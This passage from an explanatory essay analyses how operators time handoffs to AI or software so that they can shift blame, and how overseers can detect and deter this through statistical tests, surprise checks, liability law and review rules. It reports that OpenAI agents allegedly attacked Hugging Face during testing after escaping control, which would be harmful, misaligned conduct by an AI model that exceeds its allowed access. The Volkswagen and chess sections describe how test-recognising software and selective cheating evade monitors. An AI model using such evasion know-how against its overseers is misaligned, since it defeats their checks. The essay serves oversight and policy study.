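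The auditor can also adjust for too much. The refund manager sent every contentious claim to the software and no others. An auditor who compared contentious claims only with other contentious claims would find nothing unusual, because the adjustment would hide the conduct under investigation. The auditor should adjust for urgency, which is a reason to use fast software whether or not anyone is watching, but not for the likelihood of a complaint, which matters mostly to someone who fears blame. Some features, such as the difficulty of a claim, could matter for either reason, so an honest auditor would report the result with and without adjusting for them.

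### Run the same test on dummy periods

The figure of 4.6 standard errors assumes that the decisions are independent, but a manager who changes one setting can move forty requests to the software at once. Real shares therefore vary more than the formula predicts. A simple check is to run the same test on ordinary periods in which nothing sensitive happened.

The auditor could divide the other 900 requests into nine blocks of 100. Suppose the software decided 8, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 22, 35 and 38 requests in these blocks, for the same total of 180. An office that reached 38 in an uneventful month could easily reach 40 in an election month. If all nine figures had been between 15 and 25, the election month's 40 would stand out.

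Nine dummy periods are too few for a firm conclusion. Even if the election had no effect, its month would have the highest of the ten figures one time in ten. The auditor could get more periods from earlier years or similar offices, and should choose ones that resemble the real period. For an election in January, the best comparison is with earlier Januaries that had no election.

### Check whether the operator could foresee trouble

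The auditor should then check whether the software received the requests the office could expect to go badly. Bad outcomes are weak evidence of this, because the software may have caused them. For example, a strict program will anger tenants whichever requests it gets.

A better method is to show reviewers each request as it stood just before the handoff, without telling them who decided it or when, and ask how likely the tenant was to complain. If the office sent likely complainants to the software only before the election, while staff kept equally urgent requests from other tenants, workload would be a poor explanation. The warning signs in executives' trading plans similarly pointed to trouble the seller might have foreseen.

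An innocent office could still produce this pattern. Politicians might press staff to favour certain tenants before an election, and a conscientious manager might send the contentious requests to software to keep that pressure from affecting the decisions.

### Most of the operators flagged may be innocent

If evasion is rare, an overseer who applies the test to many operators will accuse many innocent ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 operators are evaders. The test catches 80 per cent of them (16) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980 (49).

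| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 evaders | 16 | 4 |
| 980 other operators | 49 | 931 |

Only 16 of the 65 flagged operators are evaders, so a flagged operator is about 25 per cent likely to be guilty, not 95 per cent, even though the error rate is 5 per cent.

If a second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 13 evaders and only two or three innocent operators would fail both. But an office with burst pipes would probably fail any test based on the same month's figures, so the second test needs a different kind of evidence.

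### Look for evidence of intent

The American nurse Jane Bolding went on trial in 1988 for murdering patients. The judge excluded an alleged confession that the police had obtained through illegal coercion, which left the prosecution with little except statistics. Green and colleagues report that 57 cardiac arrests occurred while Bolding was the primary nurse on duty, and that no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An epidemiologist testified that the odds of this happening by chance were about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted Bolding because the figures showed, at most, that she was present.

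An auditor who suspects a timed handoff would look for an incriminating instruction or message. Green and colleagues argue that the absence of supporting evidence can count strongly in a suspect's favour if a guilty person would probably have left some. If the housing office needed ten people to reroute requests and their messages are only about burst pipes, the auditor should count that substantially in the office's favour. It means much less if one manager controls the switch and doesn't need to write to anybody.

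The auditor should ask the office for its explanation, but should not treat a poor answer as proof. Judges asked the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk why so many patients had died on her shifts. She could not say, and they convicted her. Independent experts later found many other possible causes, and their findings contributed to her release and exoneration.

### Chess players who use a computer for only a few moves

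Online chess has a well-studied version of this problem. Investigators look for players who copy every move from an engine, a program stronger than any human, so a more careful cheat consults the engine only a few times per game.

Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured how much a few engine suggestions improve a chess player's results. Two copies of an engine, weakened to the level of a modest club player, played each other, and a full-strength engine could suggest a few moves to White. A win counted as 1 point and a draw as half a point. White averaged 0.51 without help. One suggestion at a random moment made no real difference, and five raised the average to 0.585, but one well-timed suggestion raised it to 0.71 and two raised it to 0.82. Almost all of the benefit came from timing. Human players waste more of their advantages than engines do, so Keren estimates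 that one well-timed move would raise their average to about 0.63, which is still a large gain.

Catching such a player is much harder. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, simulated cheats who took engine moves only after the hardest positions. Over a 40-game match, with 40 moves analysed per game, their detector had almost no chance of catching someone who cheated on five or fewer moves per game. It caught 15 per cent of those who cheated on eight moves, 79 per cent at twelve and all of them at twenty. Keren's cheat needs only one or two engine moves per game. The two simulations differ too much to combine exactly, but a careful cheat can evidently gain a lot from far less help than this method can detect.

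The standard system, used by the international chess federation, compares how often a player chooses the engine's top move with how often a player of that strength would be expected to. It relies on a total, so a cheat can escape detection by playing a little worse on easy moves. Turk and Polson looked instead at the order of events. Honest players tend to play worse when the position gets harder, but the cheats in Turk and Polson's simulation played better just after it did. The table gives the chance that each detector ranks a random cheating game as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

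| How the player cheats | Totals only | Order only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little help on every move | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Normal totals, with the best moves in the hardest positions | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

These figures overstate the new detector's performance, because the games are synthetic and Turk and Polson gave their selective cheat exactly the pattern that the detector looks for. But the weakness of totals follows from logic alone, so it applies equally to the housing office. The office could send ten awkward requests to the software and take back ten easy ones. The software's monthly share would stay at 20 per cent, and the comparison of shares would find nothing. The auditor should therefore check who received the requests that were likely to cause trouble, even when the shares look normal.

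Turk and Polson also offer a way to monitor someone continuously. An overseer who repeats an ordinary test every month will eventually flag almost everyone. Their method instead starts each player with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by a factor after every game. An unremarkable game might multiply the score by 0.64, while a game that an honest player would produce only once in a thousand multiplies it by almost 18. Because the factors average no more than 1 for an honest player, the chance that an honest player's score ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, however often the overseer looks. This guarantee depends on knowing what honest play looks like, and an overseer may not know that for an office that has just changed its software. A low score also does not show innocence, since light cheating rarely raises it.

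Chess also has false alarms. In 2023 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 points out of 46 in online games, and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik insinuated that this was too unlikely to be honest. The website Chess.com ran nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. A later statistical analysis, co-written by Polson, estimated the probability that he was innocent at about 99.6 per cent. Kramnik had treated the low probability of the streak as the probability that Nakamura was honest, but a very strong player who plays thousands of games will sometimes have such a streak.

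### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars performed well only during official tests, much like the lender in inspection week. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the cars' software recognised that sequence and switched on the full emissions controls. On the road, the software reduced those controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

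Volkswagen's engineers decided in advance that the software would keep emissions within legal limits only when regulators were measuring them. This was not strictly a handoff, because control of the emissions system never passed between a person and a machine.

Routine testing by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not revealed the problem, as Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered it while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on a variety of routes. One Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found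 elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

The Volkswagen case was in effect a timing test that compared the cars' emissions in the laboratory, the sensitive period, with their emissions on the road. The gap was enormous, but it did not prove intent. For over 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave regulators data and presentations that blamed innocent technical problems. Regulators in California, working with the EPA, asked increasingly specific questions and tested the cars themselves. The EPA formally accused the company in September 2015.

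In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admitted that its employees designed the software to cheat the tests, which the timing alone could not show. In May 2006, an engineer had warned colleagues by email against using an Audi program in its current form because it was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning that its purpose was to defeat the test. Employees later destroyed documents, though the company recovered many of them. According to the Department of Justice, a court convicted Volkswagen of three felonies, including one for destroying the documents.

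A later ICCT analysis, done without such evidence, screened European diesel cars built before road testing began there in 2017 against emission thresholds. It found "suspicious" levels in 77 to 100 per cent of tests and vehicle averages, which suggests a very widespread problem. But the thresholds are based on how engines should behave, so a high reading means a prohibited device is likely but doesn't show what a particular manufacturer intended.

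### The case for unannounced checks

An overseer can make either the timing or the content of a check unpredictable. The lender would fail an inspection in an ordinary week, but Volkswagen's cars would have passed a surprise visit to the laboratory because their software recognised the test itself. The road tests exposed the cheating because they did not follow the published test sequence.

The EPA changed the content of its checks a week after accusing Volkswagen. It wrote to carmakers, telling them to expect extra tests under any conditions a car might reasonably meet in normal use (EPA, 2015). Carmakers therefore knew extra tests were coming, but not what the tests would involve. The emissions limits stayed public, so an honest manufacturer still knew what its cars had to achieve.

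Surprise visits are better at catching frequent misuse than rare misuse. Suppose the housing office is open 250 days a year and an auditor visits on five of them, chosen at random. If the office misuses the software on half of its days, the auditor has a 97 per cent chance of visiting on at least one of those days. If it does so on only five days a year, the chance is about 10 per cent. To catch occasional misuse, the auditor would do better to combine random visits with a close look at the few days when the office had most to hide.

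Where a reliable control record exists, auditors don't have to visit the office. They can choose dates at random after the year has ended and examine the requests from those days. The office cannot change its behavior for an inspection it learns about months later, although it could still falsify the record at the time. Auditors can also send realistic test requests, some before the election and some in a quiet month, to see who answers them.

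Such checks cost money and can disrupt honest offices, and fake requests take up time that real tenants need. Volkswagen is also only one case. It involved a machine that repeated the same behaviour in hundreds of thousands of cars, and a person who can improvise may be harder to surprise.

### How an evader would adapt

Volkswagen improved its cheating software while it was already in use. In 2014 its engineers made the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only once they recognised a test, partly by checking the angle of the steering wheel. They did this because they thought too much time in test mode was damaging the exhaust system. They sent the change to existing cars as an update and falsely told regulators that it was meant to improve durability and emissions. An operator that depends on recognising a test can easily get better at it, so an overseer has to keep varying the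 test.

A manager who knew how the timing test worked could get around it in several ways, the simplest being to start early. If the auditor always examines the month before an election, the office could turn the software on two months before the vote and leave it on until afterward. The auditor can respond by looking for changes near the edges of the sensitive period, but should decide before seeing the data how far from those edges to look.

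The manager could also leave the software on all year and quietly raise the score that a request needs for approval, which would not change the software's share. Or the manager could stop writing things down. That would protect a manager who works alone, but one who needs help has to tell other people something, and any of them might repeat it.

Some of these tricks reduce what the manager gains. If the office runs the software for four months instead of one, it also gives up credit for the popular decisions in those months. A manager loses less by handing over only the two or three most damaging requests a year. That will probably never trigger a statistical alarm, just as cheating on one well-timed move per game won't expose a chess player. To catch it, the auditor would have to take the year's worst refusals and ask who sent each request to the software and why.

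## Which deployment rules would discourage timed handoffs?

Rules can discourage timed handoffs without exposing every one, as long as operators expect to lose more than they gain. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that someone considering an offence compares the gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A handoff can lower the expected penalty, because an operator who gets caught may still escape part of it by blaming the AI.

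### When evasion stops paying

Let g be the operator's gain, p the chance that somebody detects the misconduct, and F the penalty the operator would face for doing the same thing personally. Let s be the share of that penalty that the handoff removes. An operator who gets caught then pays (1 − s)F, and evasion does not pay when

p(1 − s)F > g.

Suppose the gain is $10,000 and the full penalty is $200,000.

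| Share of the penalty removed (s) | What a caught operator pays | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | More than 5% |
| 0.5 | $100,000 | More than 10% |
| 0.8 | $40,000 | More than 25% |
| 0.95 | $10,000 | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, even an operator who is sure of being caught breaks even, so hiring more inspectors won't deter handoffs until the excuse is removed. Doubling F would halve the detection rates in the other rows, but it would also double the harm to any operator an overseer wrongly accused.

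Nobody seems to have measured s for a real operator, and the formula assumes that operators judge their chances correctly and care only about money. The formula is still useful for sorting rules, because most rules work by lowering s or g, or by raising p.

### Taking away the excuse

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days. Moffatt paid 1,630 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

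In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are the tribunal's reading of a defence the airline never properly explained, although later accounts often attribute them to Air Canada. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

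Blaming the chatbot therefore saved Air Canada nothing, which makes s zero. But F was tiny, because the airline had to pay only $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. Moffatt had to pursue the claim for over a year, which few customers would do for such a sum. Nothing suggests that Air Canada planned the mistake, so the case shows how a tribunal treats the excuse, but it doesn't show how to deter someone who prepares it.

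A German court reached a similar result in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the argument that users can check the answers for themselves. Air Canada had likewise argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on its website.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature put the principle into law with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. In civil cases over harm allegedly caused by an AI, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". If a customer in California sued the refund manager's employer, the employer could not argue in its defense that the software had refused the claim on its own.

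The defendant keeps every other defence, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how far others were at fault. Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* notes that the law does not create strict liability, meaning liability without fault, and that it covers every company in the supply chain, from the developer of a model to the business that uses it.

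Industry groups opposed the bill at first. TechNet, which represents technology executives, said the bill risked creating strict liability and would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. Chamber of Progress said it would discourage investment. In response, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the bill did not change the basis for liability and removed only a theoretical defence that nobody appeared to have used in California.

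By June 2025, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had a narrower complaint, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes. They accepted the bill's aim but feared a court might read it as excluding any evidence about an AI, including evidence a defendant needs to show that someone else caused the harm. Legislators then added the wording that protects such evidence. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from one of the bill's sponsors, says these changes removed the opposition.

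The law probably lowers s very little in court, because the Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with the forbidden argument. It may save time, since the Children's Advocacy Institute expects fewer motions and appeals, and earlier settlements. But the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) warns that plaintiffs may bring cases they would otherwise have dropped, which would cost the courts about $10,500 a day in staff time.

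Defendants cannot argue that the AI acted on its own, but they can still make nearly the same argument by offering evidence that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. The Legislature's analysts wrote that the bill seeks to stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, but its final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. Judges will have to distinguish the barred argument from the permitted evidence.

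That loophole is less useful to someone who timed a handoff. The refund manager sent the twenty hard claims to the software because they would probably end in refusals. Evidence that an operator chose the moment is usually also evidence that they expected trouble, so a plaintiff who can prove the timing has a good answer to the claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

A bigger weakness of AB 316 is that it lets a firm blame other people. The firm can't blame its machine, but it can still blame the human who received control a second before the crash. This tactic is less useful when that human is an employee, because firms are often liable for their employees' mistakes, but a carmaker is not liable in that way for its customers' mistakes. The law could therefore make moral crumple zones slightly more attractive to firms.

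### AB 316 in the courts

No court seems to have ruled on AB 316 yet. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, by Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, says the statute is narrow and Moffatt's case does not bind American courts. The lawyers expect defendants to rely on evidence of how they limited and supervised the system. If so, the law could also raise p a little, because firms would need better records to defend themselves.

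California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI may show how courts treat the arguments that remain. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days in July. The Attorney General dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had allegedly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The claims rest on consumer protection and public nuisance law.

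*Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage of the complaint alleging that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only incidents from before July would be strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The state has not yet proved any of this.

AB 316 does not apply to criminal cases, where blaming the machine may still work. In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered Amazon's attempt to keep the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent off its website. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that, under the court's reading of the federal hacking law, a person and not the agent gains access to a computer, though it can be hard to work out which person. But the law requires intentional access, so if an agent breaks into a system and no human decided that it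 should, prosecutors may have nobody to charge. For crimes that require intent, a person who gives a machine a vague goal could in principle escape punishment entirely, and limiting civil defences would not change that.

### Keeping the earlier controller responsible

An attribution window lowers s for an operator who hands over control just before harm occurs. NHTSA uses its 30-second window only to decide which crashes a company must report. A stronger rule would presume that whoever ran the system 30 seconds before an accident shares responsibility for it, unless they can show otherwise. The warehouse firm could not escape responsibility by passing its vehicle to the remote supervisor one second before impact.

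The firm could respond by handing over control 31 seconds before impact, but the supervisor would then have 31 seconds to stop the vehicle, which is probably enough. A window can therefore help even when an operator deliberately hands over control before it starts, if the window is longer than a person needs to understand the situation and act. That might be half a minute for a car and several weeks for the housing office.

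The other side must be able to rebut the presumption, because an automatic rule would have made Tesla responsible for the car's speed in the Katy crash. Using this kind of window to assign fault is only a proposal.

A regulator could also require a firm to name one person who answers for each automated system, so that the firm could no longer say that nobody in particular had decided to use it. British financial regulators already hold named senior managers responsible for parts of a bank's business. In 2023 they fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018, because he had not made sure that the bank properly supervised the supplier. The fine shows that regulators can hold an individual responsible for a system that another company ran, but it doesn't show that the threat of being held responsible prevents misconduct.

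A dishonest firm could name a junior employee who has no power over the system, so that this person takes the blame if something goes wrong. The rule should therefore require that the named person can refuse to deploy the system and can shut it off. It should also cover whoever orders a handoff, because the refund manager may not be the person who signed the form.

### Raising the chance of detection

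A rule could require operators to declare in advance when control will switch. The housing office might announce that software decides routine repair requests whenever more than 200 are waiting. If the software then takes over with only 90 waiting, the auditor can see without statistics that the office departed from its rule, and the office would have to explain that one switch. An honest office benefits too, because it can show that the rule predated the election.

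Operators can write the handoff conditions to suit themselves. "Software will decide complex requests" would allow almost anything, and a queue limit that the office reaches only in election season would let it time handoffs to elections under a seemingly neutral rule. Executives' share-trading plans are also declared in advance, and some executives still seem to have gamed them by choosing when to adopt or cancel a plan. Regulators should check when an operator changes its conditions, as well as whether it follows them. For most uses of AI, the requirement to declare conditions in advance is only a proposal.

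Requiring operators to log a reason for each switch would cover cases that the declared conditions leave out. UN rules already require some self-driving cars to record what triggered a switch, but requiring people to record why they switched at that moment is also mostly a proposal. It would take an honest operator only a few seconds per switch. Operators will soon learn to write bland reasons, so the log helps only if somebody compares the reasons with the cases.

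An overseer also needs a way to deal with missing records, because otherwise evaders would be safest keeping none. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that any such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. A court could likewise presume that the operator was in control when a control record is missing. This presumption should apply only where the law required the record, since a small firm may not have kept one for innocent reasons.

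Random inspection has the best evidence, though it comes from another field. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), by the economist Benjamin Olken, describes an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Government auditors normally checked about 4 per cent of such projects. Olken arranged for some villages to learn beforehand that auditors would certainly check theirs, then had engineers estimate what each road had cost. Telling villages to expect an audit reduced missing spending from roughly 28 to 19 per cent of the total.

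This supports the idea that raising p reduces misconduct, but most of the losses continued even when an audit was certain. One likely reason is that officials rarely faced serious punishment, so (1 − s)F remained small. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, a practice auditors found harder to challenge. Operators whose switching is inspected might similarly start adjusting something the inspectors don't measure, such as the score a request needs for approval.

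Inspections also have to be frequent enough to deter misuse. The housing auditor has a chance of just under 10 per cent of catching rare misuse. With the gain and penalty in the table, that would deter the office if it had no excuse, but not if blaming the software halved the penalty.

### Making a handoff less worthwhile

A cooling-off period lowers g because the useful moment may pass before the machine can act. Suppose a city requires 30 days' notice before a housing office gives its software new kinds of request. An official who learns on Monday of a damaging case that needs an answer by Friday cannot send it to the software in time. The official could still give notice a month before a known event such as an election, so the rule works best against handoffs prompted by sudden trouble.

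Share trading provides the only large test of this rule. The 90-day wait almost ended quick sales under trading plans, but researchers disagree about whether executives' overall profits fell. Executives can usually delay a sale briefly without harming anyone, but many handoffs cannot wait. YouTube, for example, could not have left its moderation unattended for 90 days in March 2020. A workable version would let operators switch immediately in an emergency if they report it and accept an outside review within a few weeks. Some operators would then call every handoff an emergency, but their written reports would leave a record of those claims.

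Interfaces that require specific instructions instead of vague goals might reduce misconduct at the moment of delegation, as they seemed to in the die-roll experiments. A lender's software could ask staff to write each ground for refusal instead of offering a dial between "cautious" and "profitable". Anyone who wanted an improper result would have to describe it, which many people dislike doing. The description would also be strong evidence later, so this rule would raise p as well as lower g.

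Researchers have tested such interfaces only in experiments with small payments. Operators who have already decided to break the law may not mind writing the instruction, or may phrase it so that it looks harmless. Specific instructions also don't suit general-purpose AI agents, which people use largely to avoid spelling out every step.

### Checking that a person really decided

Some laws apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone, so an operator can avoid them by having a person click "approve". In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the report is right, the doctors signed refusals for claims they could not have read.

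The European Union's data protection law restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and seriously affect someone. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a loan applicant a low score, and a lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency gave only a general outline and said its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA's position in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The EU judges noted that, under a narrower reading, the agency would owe no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how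 the score was calculated.

This test is based on how much influence the machine had rather than who acted last. It would probably cover a recruiter who almost always follows a ranking. But the court did not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the test to apply, and an operator could occasionally override the software to make its influence look weaker.

Courts can also examine the human review itself. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to cut off drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had checked the decisions, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. European data protection authorities similarly advise that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider the relevant information.

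The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software. Providers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its results and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign people with suitable training and authority to oversee it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or similar traits, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Like the Act's logging duties, most of these do not apply yet, so nobody knows how well they work.

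Rules that require human oversight may not discourage timed handoffs. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then make a bad system look safe and shift responsibility to the people who operate it. An operator could exploit this by appointing a reviewer who has the legal power to object but receives 400 cases a day.

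### California's law on automated firing

California will soon require a stricter kind of review under SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026 (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). Tobey, Carr and Atleson explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) that the law bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, which no other US state does. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the result.

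CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes rules that take effect on July 1, 2027. A reviewer can check the system's output against personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews, and the employer may not use output that the reviewer cannot corroborate. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied mainly on software and name someone to contact.

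According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill required "an independent investigation". The final version lets the reviewer instead corroborate the result with the same data that the software used. This is a much weaker check, because a person who rereads faulty attendance records will confirm the software's mistake. Employers can also say that they didn't rely solely or primarily on the software, just as some employers in New York can adjust the weight they give a score. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill's broad definitions and undefined standards would make it hard to obey.

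The civil penalty for a violation, F, may be only $500. At that amount, an employer that saves $2,000 by skipping a proper review has no financial reason to stop, even if it expects to be caught every time. The state can also order the employer to reinstate the worker, which may deter employers more than the fine.

Regulators could test reviewers directly instead of judging them by their paperwork. Airport security managers already insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice. An auditor could add 20 wrong recommendations to a reviewer's queue and cancel them before they affect anyone. A reviewer who reads the cases might catch 15, while one who approves everything would catch none. The method works in airports, but it is only a proposal for testing people who review AI decisions.

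### When strict rules prevent good handoffs

All these rules also affect honest operators. Suppose a housing manager would save $1,000 by using software in a busy week, and tenants would get faster repairs. If the manager sees a 1 per cent chance that an auditor will wrongly treat the handoff as evasion, which carries a $200,000 penalty, the expected cost is $2,000. That is more than the saving, so the manager will leave the software off and tenants will wait longer for repairs. Raising F makes this worse, and so does using a test that flags many innocent operators.

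Driving is the clearest example because a machine may take over to prevent harm. Automatic emergency braking acts in the last second before a crash, so a rule that treated every late handoff as suspicious would discourage a feature that saves lives. A sleepy driver may also be safer letting a capable self-driving car take over, but might hesitate if the law held them responsible for whatever the car did next.

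Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deliberately relieves the human of some of that responsibility. It applies to cars that the government has authorised as able to drive themselves safely, not to driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is not criminally liable for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the authorities deal with the company that took responsibility for the car when the government authorised it.

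The user keeps other duties, such as insuring the car and staying fit to drive, so the Act would not excuse a drunk user. When the car needs the user to take over, it must give a warning and enough time to respond. The protection continues during that time and then ends, even if the user has not taken control because they slept through the warning. This works like an attribution window that runs forwards from the warning, so the company cannot escape blame by issuing one a second before impact.

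The Act grew out of a 2022 report by the Law Commissions, the bodies that advise on law reform in Britain. They pointed out that people find it hard to watch a machine passively and then react quickly. Punishing people for failing at this would create more moral crumple zones without making them more attentive.

Under a 2018 British law, the insurer pays for injuries that an insured car causes while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Victims therefore do not have to wait for a dispute about control to end. The law also penalises bad handoffs without discouraging good ones, because the insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was entirely due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

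For driving offences, the Act sets the user's s at 1, which makes a false claim that the car was driving very valuable. A speeding driver could switch the system on when a police car appears and say that it had been on all along. The protection depends on a reliable record of when the system was in control. It also depends on the company facing a real penalty, because otherwise the Act would remove the blame from one party without placing it on another. The government planned to have the Act's full system working in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested it.

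### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Main effect | Handoffs it best deters | Tested or proposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on blaming the AI | Lowers s | Claimed handoffs | In force in California; effect unknown |
| Attribution window | Lowers s | Control returned just before harm | Used for US crash reports; proposed for fault |
| Named responsible person | Lowers s | Handoffs that a firm orders | Used in British banking; effect on handoffs unknown |
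| Switching conditions declared in advance | Raises p | Switches in sensitive periods | Mostly proposed |
| Logged reason for each switch | Raises p | Switches made case by case | Some cars record triggers; human reasons mostly proposed |
| Random inspection | Raises p | Machines switched off for inspectors | Tested on road building, not on handoffs |
| Cooling-off period | Lowers g | Sudden, opportunistic switches | Tested on share sales, with mixed results |
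| Specific instructions | Lowers g, raises p | Misconduct through vague goals | Tested only in experiments |
| Test of genuine human review | Lowers s, raises p | False claims that a person decided | Applied by European courts; California's starts in 2027 |

The rules multiply each other's effects. Suppose an operator can gain $10,000 from a timed handoff, the full penalty is $200,000, overseers detect 10 per cent of cases, and blaming the machine removes 80 per cent of the penalty. The expected penalty is $4,000, so evasion pays. Doubling the detection rate raises the expected penalty to $8,000, still less than the gain. If detection stays at 10 per cent but regulators limit the excuse so that it removes only 20 per cent of the penalty, the expected penalty is $16,000 and evasion no longer pays.

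Inspections matter more under less generous assumptions. If the excuse cut the expected penalty by only 20 per cent and overseers detected 4 per cent of cases, that penalty would be $6,400. Abolishing the excuse would raise it to $8,000, while doubling detection would raise it to $12,800. A regulator therefore needs to know roughly how much operators gain from blaming a machine before choosing between a law like AB 316 and more inspectors. The Senate committee found no one who had won with that defence, which suggests that the excuse was already weak, at least in California's civil courts, and that low detection may be the bigger problem.
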